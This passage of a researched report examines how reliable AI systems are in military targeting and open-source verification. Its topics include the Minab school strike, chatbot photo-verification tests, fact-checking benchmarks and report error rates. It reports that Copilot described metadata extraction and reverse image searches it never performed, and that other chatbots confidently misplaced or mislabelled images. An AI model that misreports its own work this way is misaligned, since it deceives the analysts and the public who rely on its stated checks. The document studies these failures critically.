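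The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do so and had committed a war crime. The mission rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base had hit the school by accident, according to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026). It concluded that the US had aimed at the school building and acted recklessly. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

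The mission also reported that the US had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The accounts of the old database entry don't mention a commander, and it isn't clear how the two fit together. Planners may have had a tip about a person and used the old record to decide what kind of building he was in. If so, they were wrong about both the person and the building's use, and checking either might have saved the school. US officials didn't respond to the mission's requests for information, according to Lotz (2026), *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*.

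The Pentagon's investigation remains the most important missing evidence. According to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), the Pentagon planned in October to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections. By October 23, it had not announced a release date. Nearly everything known about the database and the warnings comes from unnamed officials, and much of it reached the public through a few news organisations that then cited one another.

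### How many people died

Published death tolls range from about 150 to 182. Iranian officials in Geneva said in March that 168 children had died (Al-Monitor, 2026). In April the local prosecutor lowered an earlier total of 168 to 156 and said that 120 of the dead were students. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives the UN mission's figures.

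| Who gave the figure | When | Deaths | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva | March | 150 students | Ali and Stewart |
| Iranian officials in Geneva | March | 168 children | Al-Monitor |
| Iranian authorities | March | At least 175 people | Human Rights Watch |
| Minab County prosecutor | April | 156 people, including 120 students | Airwars |
| Iranian state media | July | 168 children and 14 teachers | The New Arab |
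| UN fact-finding mission | September | 157 people, including 123 children | EconoTimes |
| Airwars | October | At least 157 people, including 123 children | Airwars |

The highest figure may be a mistake in which someone took 168, the total number of deaths Iranian state media had reported earlier, as the number of children and then added the teachers. Airwars's figures are the most useful because it matched every death in its minimum count to a name. The UN mission's numbers are identical, but this may not be independent confirmation, since one may have relied on the other.

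Many news reports also called Shajareh Tayyebeh a girls' school, but it had boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs, and the prosecutor's list has 73 boys and 47 girls. This error did no comparable harm, but it shows how easily a wrong description of a building spreads. The next section covers a photo of the victims' graves that people also misidentified.

### What part did AI play?

People immediately suspected AI, partly because the US military was using Maven on a large scale and Maven included Anthropic's Claude. US investigators looked at whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame, but in early accounts officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error (reprinted in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*).

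A week later, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who compile target lists. They said the compound had probably been on a list that US forces had built over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. By their account, AI had little to do with the targeting of the school, and better use of it might have saved the children, since a web search would have found the school. Crootof also blames the Pentagon's targeting process, though she thinks AI can spread bad data faster and make people more confident in it.

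Bloomberg's September reporting, based on people involved in the unreleased inquiry, made AI's role look more important. According to Chennamkulath's summary, the inquiry found a chain of failures, including outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. EconoTimes adds that Maven's recommended targets for the first day included the site, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Bloomberg didn't report that the software ordered or carried out the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

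These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People apparently supplied the false label, Maven passed it on in a recommendation, and other people accepted the recommendation. The accounts mainly disagree about whether the staff would have checked the label if it had reached them more slowly or in a less convincing form. An experiment could test that, but no public evidence settles it for Minab. A later section discusses automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine.

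Speed probably made checking harder. Bloomberg reported that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. In US exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff, according to CSIS. Checking 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take one person 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian casualty team from ten people to one, according to Air Force Times. No specialist in civilian harm assessed the school before the strike, which Bloomberg linked to such cuts. Much of this checking could have been done before the war, though, because buildings are fixed targets.

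Claude's role is even less clear. The Decoder writes that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes Claude as an add-on that helps people use Maven's other parts and gives no targeting recommendations. Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "target identification", among other things. These descriptions can't all be right unless "identify" and "suggest" mean something weaker than they seem to.

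No published finding shows that a language model misclassified the school. The reported error was already in the database, and the accounts of Bloomberg's investigation attribute the recommendation to Maven as a whole, which also contains image-recognition software and ordinary data processing. A language model may have summarised or ranked the entry, or may never have processed it, and it may be impossible to find out. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation of another strike, quotes a US military spokesperson as saying there was "no way of knowing" whether particular strikes had relied on AI.

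It is also hard to know whether a language model would have prevented the strike. An agent that searched the web for the address might well have found the school's website, but Maven runs on classified networks, so someone would have had to give the agent access to web material. An analyst had noticed the change seven years earlier, but the note was in an unconnected tool and never reached the people who chose the targets. An AI-written note in the same tool wouldn't have reached them either.

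### Using AI to recheck targets

The US military has since started using AI to look for such errors. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, which builds Maven, made dozens of changes to the platform. The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more open-source intelligence to show civilian activity near a target and tightened its pre-strike reviews.

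So an AI-enabled system now does almost exactly the task for which there is no public accuracy figure. Its usefulness will depend on how many outdated entries it flags and how many false alarms it raises. In the invented list of 1,000 sites, 14 were no longer military. Suppose the system flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. It would flag about 11 outdated entries and 49 correct ones, so analysts would have about 60 sites to examine instead of 1,000. That would be a great improvement, but about three civilian sites would remain on the list, and analysts might trust those entries more because they had passed a check.

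If analysts find that four out of five flags are false alarms, they may start to dismiss them, as officials reportedly dismissed the earlier alerts about old intelligence. Some targeting experts favour a simpler check, according to the Los Angeles Times, in which software compares each target with public services such as Google Maps and sends any mismatch to a person. This check would probably catch a school with a website more reliably than one that had opened the month before.

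Maven still can't correct the official database. If an analyst agrees with a flag and removes a school from one day's list, someone must also change the database entry, or the next plan could list the building as a naval facility again.

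## How often do models misjudge news images and claims?

In a test from August 2025, seven chatbots fully identified the origin of a press photo in only 14 of 280 attempts. Chatbots seem to be much better at judging written claims. In July 2026, six chatbots corrected false stories pushed by Russia, China and Iran about three-quarters of the time. But both tests covered events that others had already reported or checked, and analysts often can't wait for that.

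An image's provenance is its origin, including who made it, when and where. Geolocation establishes only where. A model could identify the exact street in the Dorvik video from the water tower and the church, but the video might still be two years old. If a news agency has published a picture with a caption, a reverse image search may establish all three facts in a minute.

To check a written claim, such as "a strike hit Dr. Maren's clinic in Dorvik this morning", the model has to find documents about it and decide whether they support it, contradict it or do neither. It may miss the right document, or find it and misread it.

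### Ten press photos

The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, tested chatbots on ten press photos of events that often attract misinformation, such as floods, earthquakes and protests. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* describes the test, which covered Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and two versions of ChatGPT. Researchers asked each chatbot whether the photo was real, and for its location, date and source. An answer passed only if the location, date and photographer were all correct. A fact-checker could have found these fairly quickly by following links from a reverse image search.

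Only 5% of the seven chatbots' answers passed. The best model, GPT-5 Thinking, passed just over a quarter of the time. If the researchers divided the queries equally, about 11 of its 40 answers passed, compared with about three of the other six chatbots' combined 240.

The pass mark was strict, and an investigator often doesn't need the photographer's name. The chatbots got the location right more often than the date, and the date more often than the photographer, so 5% understates how often they located a photo correctly.

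The chatbots did badly mainly because of how they searched. A reverse image search turns the colours, shapes and textures of a picture into a digital fingerprint and looks for matches. Most of the chatbots instead described the picture in words and searched for those words, which can fit many pictures. One version of ChatGPT mistook a house damaged by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco for one shelled in Ukraine, because both photos showed a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling. GPT-5 did better partly because it sometimes seemed to run a real image search and returned links to pages with the same photo.

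Working from visual clues, as models did in Bellingcat's trials, is useful when an image has no published copy, but if a copy exists, finding it is much better. All the models in the Tow Center's test are now old, and it is unclear whether anyone has repeated the test with newer ones.

### The "Venice Beach" shirt

Perplexity's paid search mode got only one of the ten photos completely right, a picture of people walking through flooded streets in Valencia, Spain, on October 30, 2024. It identified a Spanish-style number plate, southern European buildings and muddy brown water, then searched for floods that matched. After finding the right city and date, it looked for photographers who had covered the flooding until it found the right one.

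Grok's research mode picked up many of the same clues, but it also read the words "Venice Beach" on someone's shirt. It narrowed the search to Venice Beach in California and Venice in Italy. The other clues pointed to Europe, so it answered that the photo showed floods in Venice, Italy.

The European clues should have led Grok to discount the shirt. Instead, Grok used them to choose between two places the shirt had suggested. A reviewer who checked only that last step would have found little wrong, since the car did look European and Venice does flood. A better check is to ask how likely each clue would be if the photo came from somewhere else. People wear "Venice Beach" shirts in many countries, so this one was almost no evidence of location.

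Naming the wrong person can also lead a chatbot to give the wrong date and photographer. Most of the chatbots recognised the Vatican in a May 2025 photo of Pope Leo XIV, but identified him as Pope Francis or Benedict XVI and gave a date and photographer to match. CJR suggests they may have misidentified him because far more pictures of the earlier popes were available for training.

### Copilot's invented checks

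When the researchers gave Copilot a screenshot of a photo from the Myanmar earthquake, it concluded that John Smith had taken the photo on June 23, 2025, at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. It reported extracting the file's metadata, running reverse image searches on Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex, using a Bellingcat tool that analyses shadows, and looking up US copyright records.

The screenshot contained no metadata to extract. Copilot had made up the report, including its tools, coordinates and sources. A language model can describe a check it never ran, so the description isn't evidence that the check took place. An analyst needs evidence from outside the answer, such as a working link to a page with the same photo or the software's log of the tools it ran.

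Chatbots can also call a real photo fake because of a doubtful search. GPT-5 called a Reuters photo of destruction in Gaza AI-generated, saying a "thorough reverse search" had not found it in reputable news outlets. But every photo in the test was authentic and widely published. Each of the seven chatbots labelled at least one AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so for six. Sometimes a chatbot called the downloaded file AI-generated and a screenshot of the same photo real, or the other way round.

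This kind of error had already misled people outside the test. In June 2025 California's governor posted a photo of National Guard members sleeping on a floor in Los Angeles. Some people submitted it to ChatGPT, got the answer that it was fake, and accused him of sharing a fake image. The digital image expert Hany Farid, whose team authenticated the photo, described the episode in NPR's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025).

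In the Tow Center's test, the chatbots' research modes gave more answers, but not necessarily more correct ones. The chatbots were more likely to decline or express doubt in their ordinary modes. An analyst who switches to a slower, supposedly more careful mode may therefore get more confident errors.

### What 130,000 posts can show

Since March 2025, X users have been able to tag Grok in a reply to ask about a post. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, examined how they used it when Israel and Iran went to war that June. DFRLab collected about 450,000 of Grok's posts from four days. A language model classified nearly 130,000 of them as about the conflict, and almost half of those concerned misinformation or verification.

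Those 130,000 posts show what people asked about, but not how often Grok was wrong, because nobody checked them all for errors. DFRLab compared Grok's answers about one AI-generated video, which supposedly showed the ruins of Tel Aviv's airport. The man who posted it insisted it was real and challenged people to ask Grok. Grok's answer contradicted him. Hundreds of others then asked as well, and Grok replied 312 times.

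Grok's answers about whether a video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport sometimes changed within a minute. Some confirmed the damage and others denied it. Some placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and cited words such as "Beirut Airport" that don't appear in the video. Before X added a community note, a correction written by users, 31% of Grok's replies confirmed that the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport, and another 3% confirmed the damage but named a different airport. After the note appeared, Grok cited it 67 times when calling the video inauthentic, but still sometimes treated the footage as real.

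The 31% is a proper error rate, but only for one video over a few hours. DFRLab also examined more than 170 of Grok's answers to a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. Grok consistently replied that it couldn't verify the rumour, which was a good answer, so the error rate evidently depends heavily on the post.

Grok also accepted a fake video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv as real, citing reports from CBS News, CNN and other outlets. The reports were accurate, but they were about the war, not the video. An investigator has to establish separately that an event happened and that a video shows it.

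Other chatbots had similar difficulties with one picture that NPR showed them. ChatGPT and Gemini correctly said it wasn't from the current conflict, but then attributed it to other military operations. Claude said it couldn't authenticate the picture, which was less informative but not misleading.

### The graves in Minab

*Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes a photo that Iran's foreign minister posted a few days after the strike on the school in Minab. It showed rows of small, freshly dug graves. Accounts run by some of the Iranian opposition abroad immediately called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed that it was authentic.

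ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026), a review by a group that works on access to information in Iran, reports that Grok told X users that pictures of the graves came from Jakarta, Indonesia, and at other times explained the same pictures differently. Grok also wrongly attributed footage of the strike to a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. Earlier, it had misidentified a photo of a young girl begging for food in Gaza as one from Iraq in 2014, according to the German broadcaster DW.

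A fake picture of the Minab burials was also circulating. A forensics expert told the British fact-checking charity Full Fact that it was AI-generated, and it didn't match the images of graves that Iranian state media had released. When Full Fact later showed several chatbots what was probably the same picture, Grok and one version of Gemini called it real.

Grok placed a real photo of the graves in the wrong country and apparently accepted a fake one as real. The fake may also have made the real photo easier to dismiss, because people who denied the deaths could truthfully say that AI images of the burials existed. Farid and other researchers call this advantage the "liar's dividend".

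Grok's answers also varied with the language of the question. ASL19 describes an apparently AI-generated video of missiles raining down. Asked in English, Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave it a date. Asked in Arabic, it connected the video with Gaza and said it had nothing to do with Iran. Both answers were wrong. Alex Mahadevan, who runs a media literacy project at the Poynter Institute, told ASL19 that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the words of the question. An analyst who asks "Does this show the strike in Dorvik?" is therefore suggesting an answer to the model.

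### Thirty-nine errors, but out of how many?

ASL19 collected examples of failure and didn't count the correct answers, so its review can't provide an error rate. The same is true of a much larger trial by Full Fact. Starting in February 2026, its reporters put neutral questions to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing a fact check, and again afterwards. In five months they found 39 major errors.

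The published list has 33 entries from before the fact checks appeared and six from after. Several entries involve more than one model, so the 33 earlier entries cover 60 wrong answers. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked. If it had put 40 claims to all five models, 60 wrong answers would be an error rate of 30%, but with 150 claims it would be 8%.

The list still shows what goes wrong. Of the 33 earlier entries, 27 concern a picture or video. In 16 of these, at least one model accepted something as real that was AI-generated, edited, or taken from a video game or television drama. In ten, the footage was real but a model misidentified the place or event. For example, several models said that a Russian gas explosion was a fire in Belfast, and Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook a religious procession in Poland for a protest in Southampton. Only one entry is a real video that a model called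 AI-generated. However, Full Fact mostly investigates suspicious material, so the models had few chances in its trial to reject something genuine.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the developer version of ChatGPT and had sent links to social media posts instead of the pictures. This may well have affected the results. ChatGPT called an AI-generated image of a political rally a car boot sale, and a Gemini model called it the back of a bus, which looks more like guessing than misreading. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims in a company retest. Full Fact had already published its articles by then, so the retest doesn't show how Gemini would have answered before anyone had checked the claims.

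### When researchers count every answer

For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, for a total of 180 answers.

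The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a success only if it corrected the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Muddled answers counted as failures, such as when Meta AI presented a false story about Ukrainian soldiers as a report by the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. Its warning that no official had confirmed the numbers came in the sixth paragraph, which a busy analyst might not have reached.

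NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search. It counted an answer as a failure if it didn't challenge the story at all, and the first page of search results as a failure if its only relevant links repeated the story. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than either, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the stories. A good result for a company's chatbot therefore doesn't necessarily apply to its search page. The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert because of a summary of this type.

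The test used only 15 stories, so a single story that fooled every chatbot would lower the success rate by almost seven percentage points. Google also objected that such questions are "rare" and don't represent normal use. That is a reasonable defence of a consumer product, but investigators often ask this kind of question.

In August, NewsGuard audited how chatbots respond to false claims that favour China. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk the claims 24% of the time and seven Chinese chatbots 53% of the time. The Chinese chatbots did worse mainly because they often declined to discuss topics that Beijing considers sensitive. The 53% includes these refusals, so the Chinese chatbots repeated the claims less often than that.

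Both audits included a question about how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president. ChatGPT pointed out that the reported figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Copilot repeated the false claim and cited a site that French officials had identified as part of a network of 13 fake news sites, according to NewsGuard. ChatGPT's answer included the apparent source of the figures, which an analyst needs to know to avoid circular reporting.

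The company Forum AI ran a broader test, with less favourable results. It put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error. This figure isn't directly comparable with NPR's result, because an answer can reject a false story and still get a date or a number wrong.

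### Answers to ordinary news questions

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025) is the largest international study of how AI assistants answer news questions. In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four assistants the same 30 questions, in 14 languages. They rated 2,709 answers, and 45% had at least one significant problem. These problems most often involved sources (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

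| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant problem with sources |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini accounts for much of the overall figure. A sourcing problem doesn't always mean a false statement, since the category includes answers that cite nothing. The 20% figure for accuracy problems is therefore closer to a misattribution rate, though it covers every kind of factual error. Many questions asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material, which may have given it more chances to miscite that broadcaster. In one case, Gemini presented a satirical Radio France segment as fact and linked to a video from The Telegraph, a British newspaper.

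Error rates varied widely with the subject of the question. Excluding problems with sources, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47% of answers about how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake. The earthquake had happened about two months earlier, but death tolls change, and old figures stay online beside the new ones.

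The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. Counting only the BBC's ratings, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in the earlier study to 37% in the later one.

The EBU said in *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). No later round seems to have appeared, so the latest figures describe assistants that are now about 18 months old.

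### Why the evidence has to be right too

Computer scientists test claim-checking under more controlled conditions. Their standard collection, AVeriTeC, contains 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated, according to *ClaimCheck* (2025). A system must find evidence and give each claim one of four labels: "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking".

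Suppose the claim is that a strike destroyed a building in Dorvik on 10 March. Satellite images showing the building standing on 9 March and gone on 11 March would support it. An image of the intact building on 11 March would refute it. If the system finds only the original caption and three sites that copied it, the right label is "not enough evidence". If one witness video shows the destruction and another seems to show the building intact a day later, the evidence conflicts.

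A system can get many labels right without checking anything. In AVerImaTeC, a newer collection of claims with pictures, 78% of the test claims are false because fact-checkers mostly write about false claims. A program that always answered "refuted" would therefore be 78% accurate. On AVeriTeC, *ClaimCheck* lists 53% accuracy for GPT-4o with no evidence, compared with 72% for a system that combined the same model with a store of web pages.

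A correct label therefore counts only if the evidence also passes a threshold. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, measured what share of the fact-checkers' evidence each system had found and required at least 30%. Fact-checkers had used about three pieces of evidence per claim, so finding one was usually enough. A language model judged whether a system's evidence matched the fact-checkers' evidence. But a system gets no credit for good evidence that the fact-checkers didn't use.

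The rule makes sense for investigators. A system might use a page about the other Dorvik to reject the claim that the clinic was a weapons store. The label may be right by luck, but an analyst who copied the reasoning into a report would be giving readers evidence about the wrong town.

| Contest | Claims | Best score | Method of comparing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC 2024 | Text | 63% | Matching words |
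| AVeriTeC 2025 | Text | 33% | Language model |
| AVerImaTeC 2026 | Text and pictures | 55% | Language model |

These scores don't show that systems became worse and then better. The 63% in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) came from a word-matching score that the organisers later replaced. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) gives both scores for the 2025 entries. The system it describes won with 33% on the new score but had 41% on the old one. Another entry had the highest old score of the five listed, 49%, but only 20% on the new one. The 2025 contest also emphasised efficiency, as *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) explains, so entrants weren't aiming only for accuracy.

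The winning team's score in the 2026 contest corresponds to 192 of 352 claims, compared with 40 for the organisers' basic system. Fact-checkers had used reverse image search for 67% of these claims, and the organisers had already run such searches and stored the results. They had also added the fact-checkers' own sources to the stored pages, so the systems had an easier search than an analyst on the open web. But many stored pages were empty or contained only menus and cookie notices, often because the site required a login. The winners collected the pages again with an automated browser and got 24% more text about the claims.

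The entrants also kept running costs down. The third-place system, described in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (Drchal, 2026), used only one model query per claim and one image search per picture. A current agent that could search repeatedly might do better.

### Finding evidence and using it

A November 2026 experiment separates the two ways of failing. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) had a small open model check 293 claims from AVeriTeC and two collections of claims drawn from Wikipedia. In one condition, the model searched a tiny store containing only evidence selected by the people who built the collections. In the other, it searched the full collections, including some 20 million Wikipedia passages.

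With the tiny stores, a single search found the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence settled, although it had retrieved that evidence for 33 of them. The model itself abstained on 15 of those 33. On the other 18 it gave a definite verdict, but automatic rules meant to catch unsupported verdicts overturned it.

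One claim was that the Labor Day holiday couldn't honour the contributions of workers. The model found a sentence saying that it does and correctly concluded that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as the verdict. Because no passage supported the claim, the rules changed the answer to "not enough information". Someone who read only the final label would probably have told the system to search more, which couldn't have fixed this error.

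With the full collections, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Letting the model plan several searches or choose its own tools didn't recover the loss. The model was small, and a stronger one might search better and make fewer mistakes. But the photo tests also showed that a longer investigation isn't necessarily more accurate.

### The first hours of an event

The claims in these collections are settled, unlike those an analyst faces on the morning of a strike. Only 6% of the AVerImaTeC test claims are labeled "not enough evidence", but that may be the right label for most claims in the first hours after a strike. Systems are also worst at giving this kind of answer. Pavlíček and colleagues note that in the 2025 AVeriTeC contest, no system scored above 0.1 out of 1 on claims with too little evidence or on claims with conflicting evidence.

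The mix of true and false claims also changes. Suppose a system accepts or rejects every claim, and it rejects 90% of false claims but accepts only 60% of true ones. On a test set of 80 false and 20 true claims, it gets 84 right, and only 10% of its rejections are mistakes. If 60 of the 100 claims on the day of an attack are true, the same system gets 72 right, and 40% of its rejections are mistakes. An analyst who relied on it would throw out 24 genuine reports, possibly including photos like the one of the graves in Minab.

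The models also rely on people having already checked a claim. Grok's answers about the airport video improved when the community note appeared, and several chatbots in Full Fact's trial corrected themselves by citing its articles. A high score on older claims may partly measure how well a model finds somebody else's verdict. Before anyone has published a verdict, a model may find little except rumours. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools are less accurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Grok repeated the invented name "Edward Crabtree" after the Bondi Beach attack, which fits that description.

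The chatbots failed even on the Tow Center's photos, which had been online for weeks or years, so lack of time doesn't explain every failure. For a new picture with no earlier copy online, their ability to work from visual clues may even be an advantage. Mahadevan recommends asking only what is visible, what the text says and what is too unclear to identify, and avoiding questions such as "Is this real?" The analyst can then check each detail separately.

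To measure how reliable models are in the first hours of an event, researchers would have to question them as it unfolds, save every answer with the time it was given, and grade all the answers once the facts are known. Full Fact's trial came close, because its reporters questioned the models before they published, but the charity listed only the failures. It is now developing a benchmark for chatbots, which would fill much of this gap if it also counts correct answers.

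## How often is a finished report wrong?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often reports that language models compile from open sources contain an error. Researchers have measured rates for two complete systems. One invented 4% of its content, and about 19% of the claims in the other's reports were wrong. Even at the lower rate, most long reports would probably contain an error, because a report with 30 claims has 30 chances to include one.

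Most tests of models, including those on AVeriTeC's fact-checked claims, grade one answer at a time. The claims in a finished report often depend on one another and on the same few sources, so a score for single answers isn't enough to estimate how often a whole report is wrong.

### Where the 4% comes from

In their July 2026 review of 74 studies, Palmieri and colleagues looked for rates of invented content, which they define as the share of statements in the finished product that are fabricated or unsupported. More than 20 of the studies name invented content as a major concern, but only one measured its rate from start to finish on an OSINT system. One in 74 slightly overstates the gap, because 14 of the studies cover subjects such as surgery and quantum computing. The reviewers extracted full details from 48 studies, and one of those had a rate. The review may also have missed some studies,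 because a single person selected them.

For a bachelor's thesis at Luiss university in Rome, *The impact of artificial intelligence on OSINT technologies*, Allam (2025) built a system that looks up documents in a knowledge base and passes them to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, which answers from them. According to the review, 92% of the facts and 96% of the citations were accurate, and 4% of the content was invented. The system completed 89% of its tasks.

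If the 92% is the share of statements that were accurate, then 8% were inaccurate, twice the share that the model invented. The other inaccurate statements may be facts that the model misread or errors already in its documents. An analyst cares about all of these errors, so 8% is the more useful figure.

The review doesn't give the number of statements behind these percentages. If there were 100, four invented statements would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 10%. Nobody else can repeat the test, because the knowledge base is private. Allam built it for the purpose, whereas an agent on the open web would find reposts, false captions and pages about namesakes. Palmieri and colleagues therefore call the 4% a floor. That seems right for the same model in worse conditions, though a newer model might invent less.

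The 19% comes from Lin and colleagues' profiles of ten consenting people. According to the study's project page, *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT Pipeline*, the system attached a citation to each claim and ran a verification loop before producing the final text, but neither step caught these errors. The task was closer to a real investigation than answering from prepared documents, because the agent had to work out which pages were about the right person.

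### Tests on analysts' own work

Quiz scores are a poor guide to how well a model does this kind of work. Palmieri and colleagues cite a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge on which GPT-4o scored 91% and human experts averaged 72%. The same model did much worse in *CyberThreat-Eval*, which Microsoft researchers built from the daily work of the company's threat analysts. Those analysts choose which articles about hacking attacks to pursue, search for more material and write a report on who carried out the attack and how.

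The researchers tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and two models they had trained further on the company's security data. Experts supplied the correct answers for the tasks in this table.

| Task | Share of the models' answers that were right | Share of the true answers found |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing articles worth analysing | 27–40% | 91–100% |
| Extracting technical traces, such as file fingerprints and internet addresses | 69–88% | Not listed |
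| Naming the attackers' techniques | 18–35% | 14–23% |

The low precision in the first row mostly wastes time, because the models accept far too many articles but miss few good ones. The errors in the last row are more serious, because a reader would take a named technique as a finding, and most of the names were wrong. A model can copy an internet address from an article, but it usually has to infer a technique from a description of what the attackers did. This is like the difference between copying a clinic's address and working out what the building is used for.

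Models can also make mistakes when they copy information. In one example, a model found the identifier of a saved version of some software and reported it as the fingerprint of a malicious file. An analyst who searched for that fingerprint would have followed a false lead.

The models also wrote short accounts of the attackers and of the attack's cause for 412 articles. GPT-4o graded these from 1 to 5, and in a check of about 100 examples, experts agreed with its grades more than 95% of the time after two rounds of changes to its instructions. These are the grades for o3-mini:

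| Quality | Who the attackers were | How the attack happened |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Accuracy | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Crediting of sources | 3.0 | 4.4 |

The accounts of the attackers were as clear as those of the attack, but less accurate and much less well sourced. A reader who judged them by their clarity would trust them too much. The first column may contain a copying mistake, though, since the paper lists almost identical grades for o3-mini and one of the specially trained models.

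Microsoft's analysts use these models inside a system that checks technical details against outside databases and uses expert feedback. The paper's text reports a 26-point gain in precision on technical traces from this system, but its results table shows gains of only about 2 to 5 points. With o3-mini, the share of correct technique names rose from 35% to 42%, so most were still wrong.

The system did find things that people had missed. It pointed out that many of the routers affected by one attack came with a blank administrator password, which an expert had not noticed after reading several articles about the attack. The paper reports that experts considered some of the larger system's drafts "publish-ready". It sets no threshold for meeting analysts' standards, although Palmieri and colleagues summarise it as showing that no model met those standards on complex questions about attackers.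 All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones would probably score higher on most of these tasks.

### Questions that no single page answers

Some findings have to be calculated from several sources. To learn which districts around Dorvik lost more than a tenth of their clinics during the war, for example, an analyst would have to find a register for each year, match the districts and compare the totals.

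*A Benchmark for Deep Information Synthesis* (Paul, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 questions of this type, covering 67 countries. One asks which countries outside Southeast Asia's regional bloc had returned to at least 95% of their 2019 visitor numbers to Singapore by 2023, and whether those visitors came for business or tourism. Each question required 4.2 web pages on average. A second person answered every question independently, and the researchers kept only those where both answers were identical, so people can solve them.

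OpenAI's o3-deep-research, a web-searching agent tested in August 2025, answered three of the 120 questions entirely correctly. About 8% of the individual values it gave were right. When a language model graded the answers and allowed small numerical differences, the score rose to 17.5%. GPT-5.2-Pro, tested in February 2026 without web tools, got about 6% of the questions entirely right.

These scores don't mean that 92% of an ordinary report would be wrong, because the researchers chose questions that nobody could answer by looking up a single fact, and one wrong number early on can spoil every value that depends on it. The results also don't include any current agents. But the scores suggest that totals, rankings and trends in a report need more checking than facts that appear on one page. The agents also did much worse on questions about Africa, where they struggled to find or combine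 the data.

### Eight chatbots and an invented society

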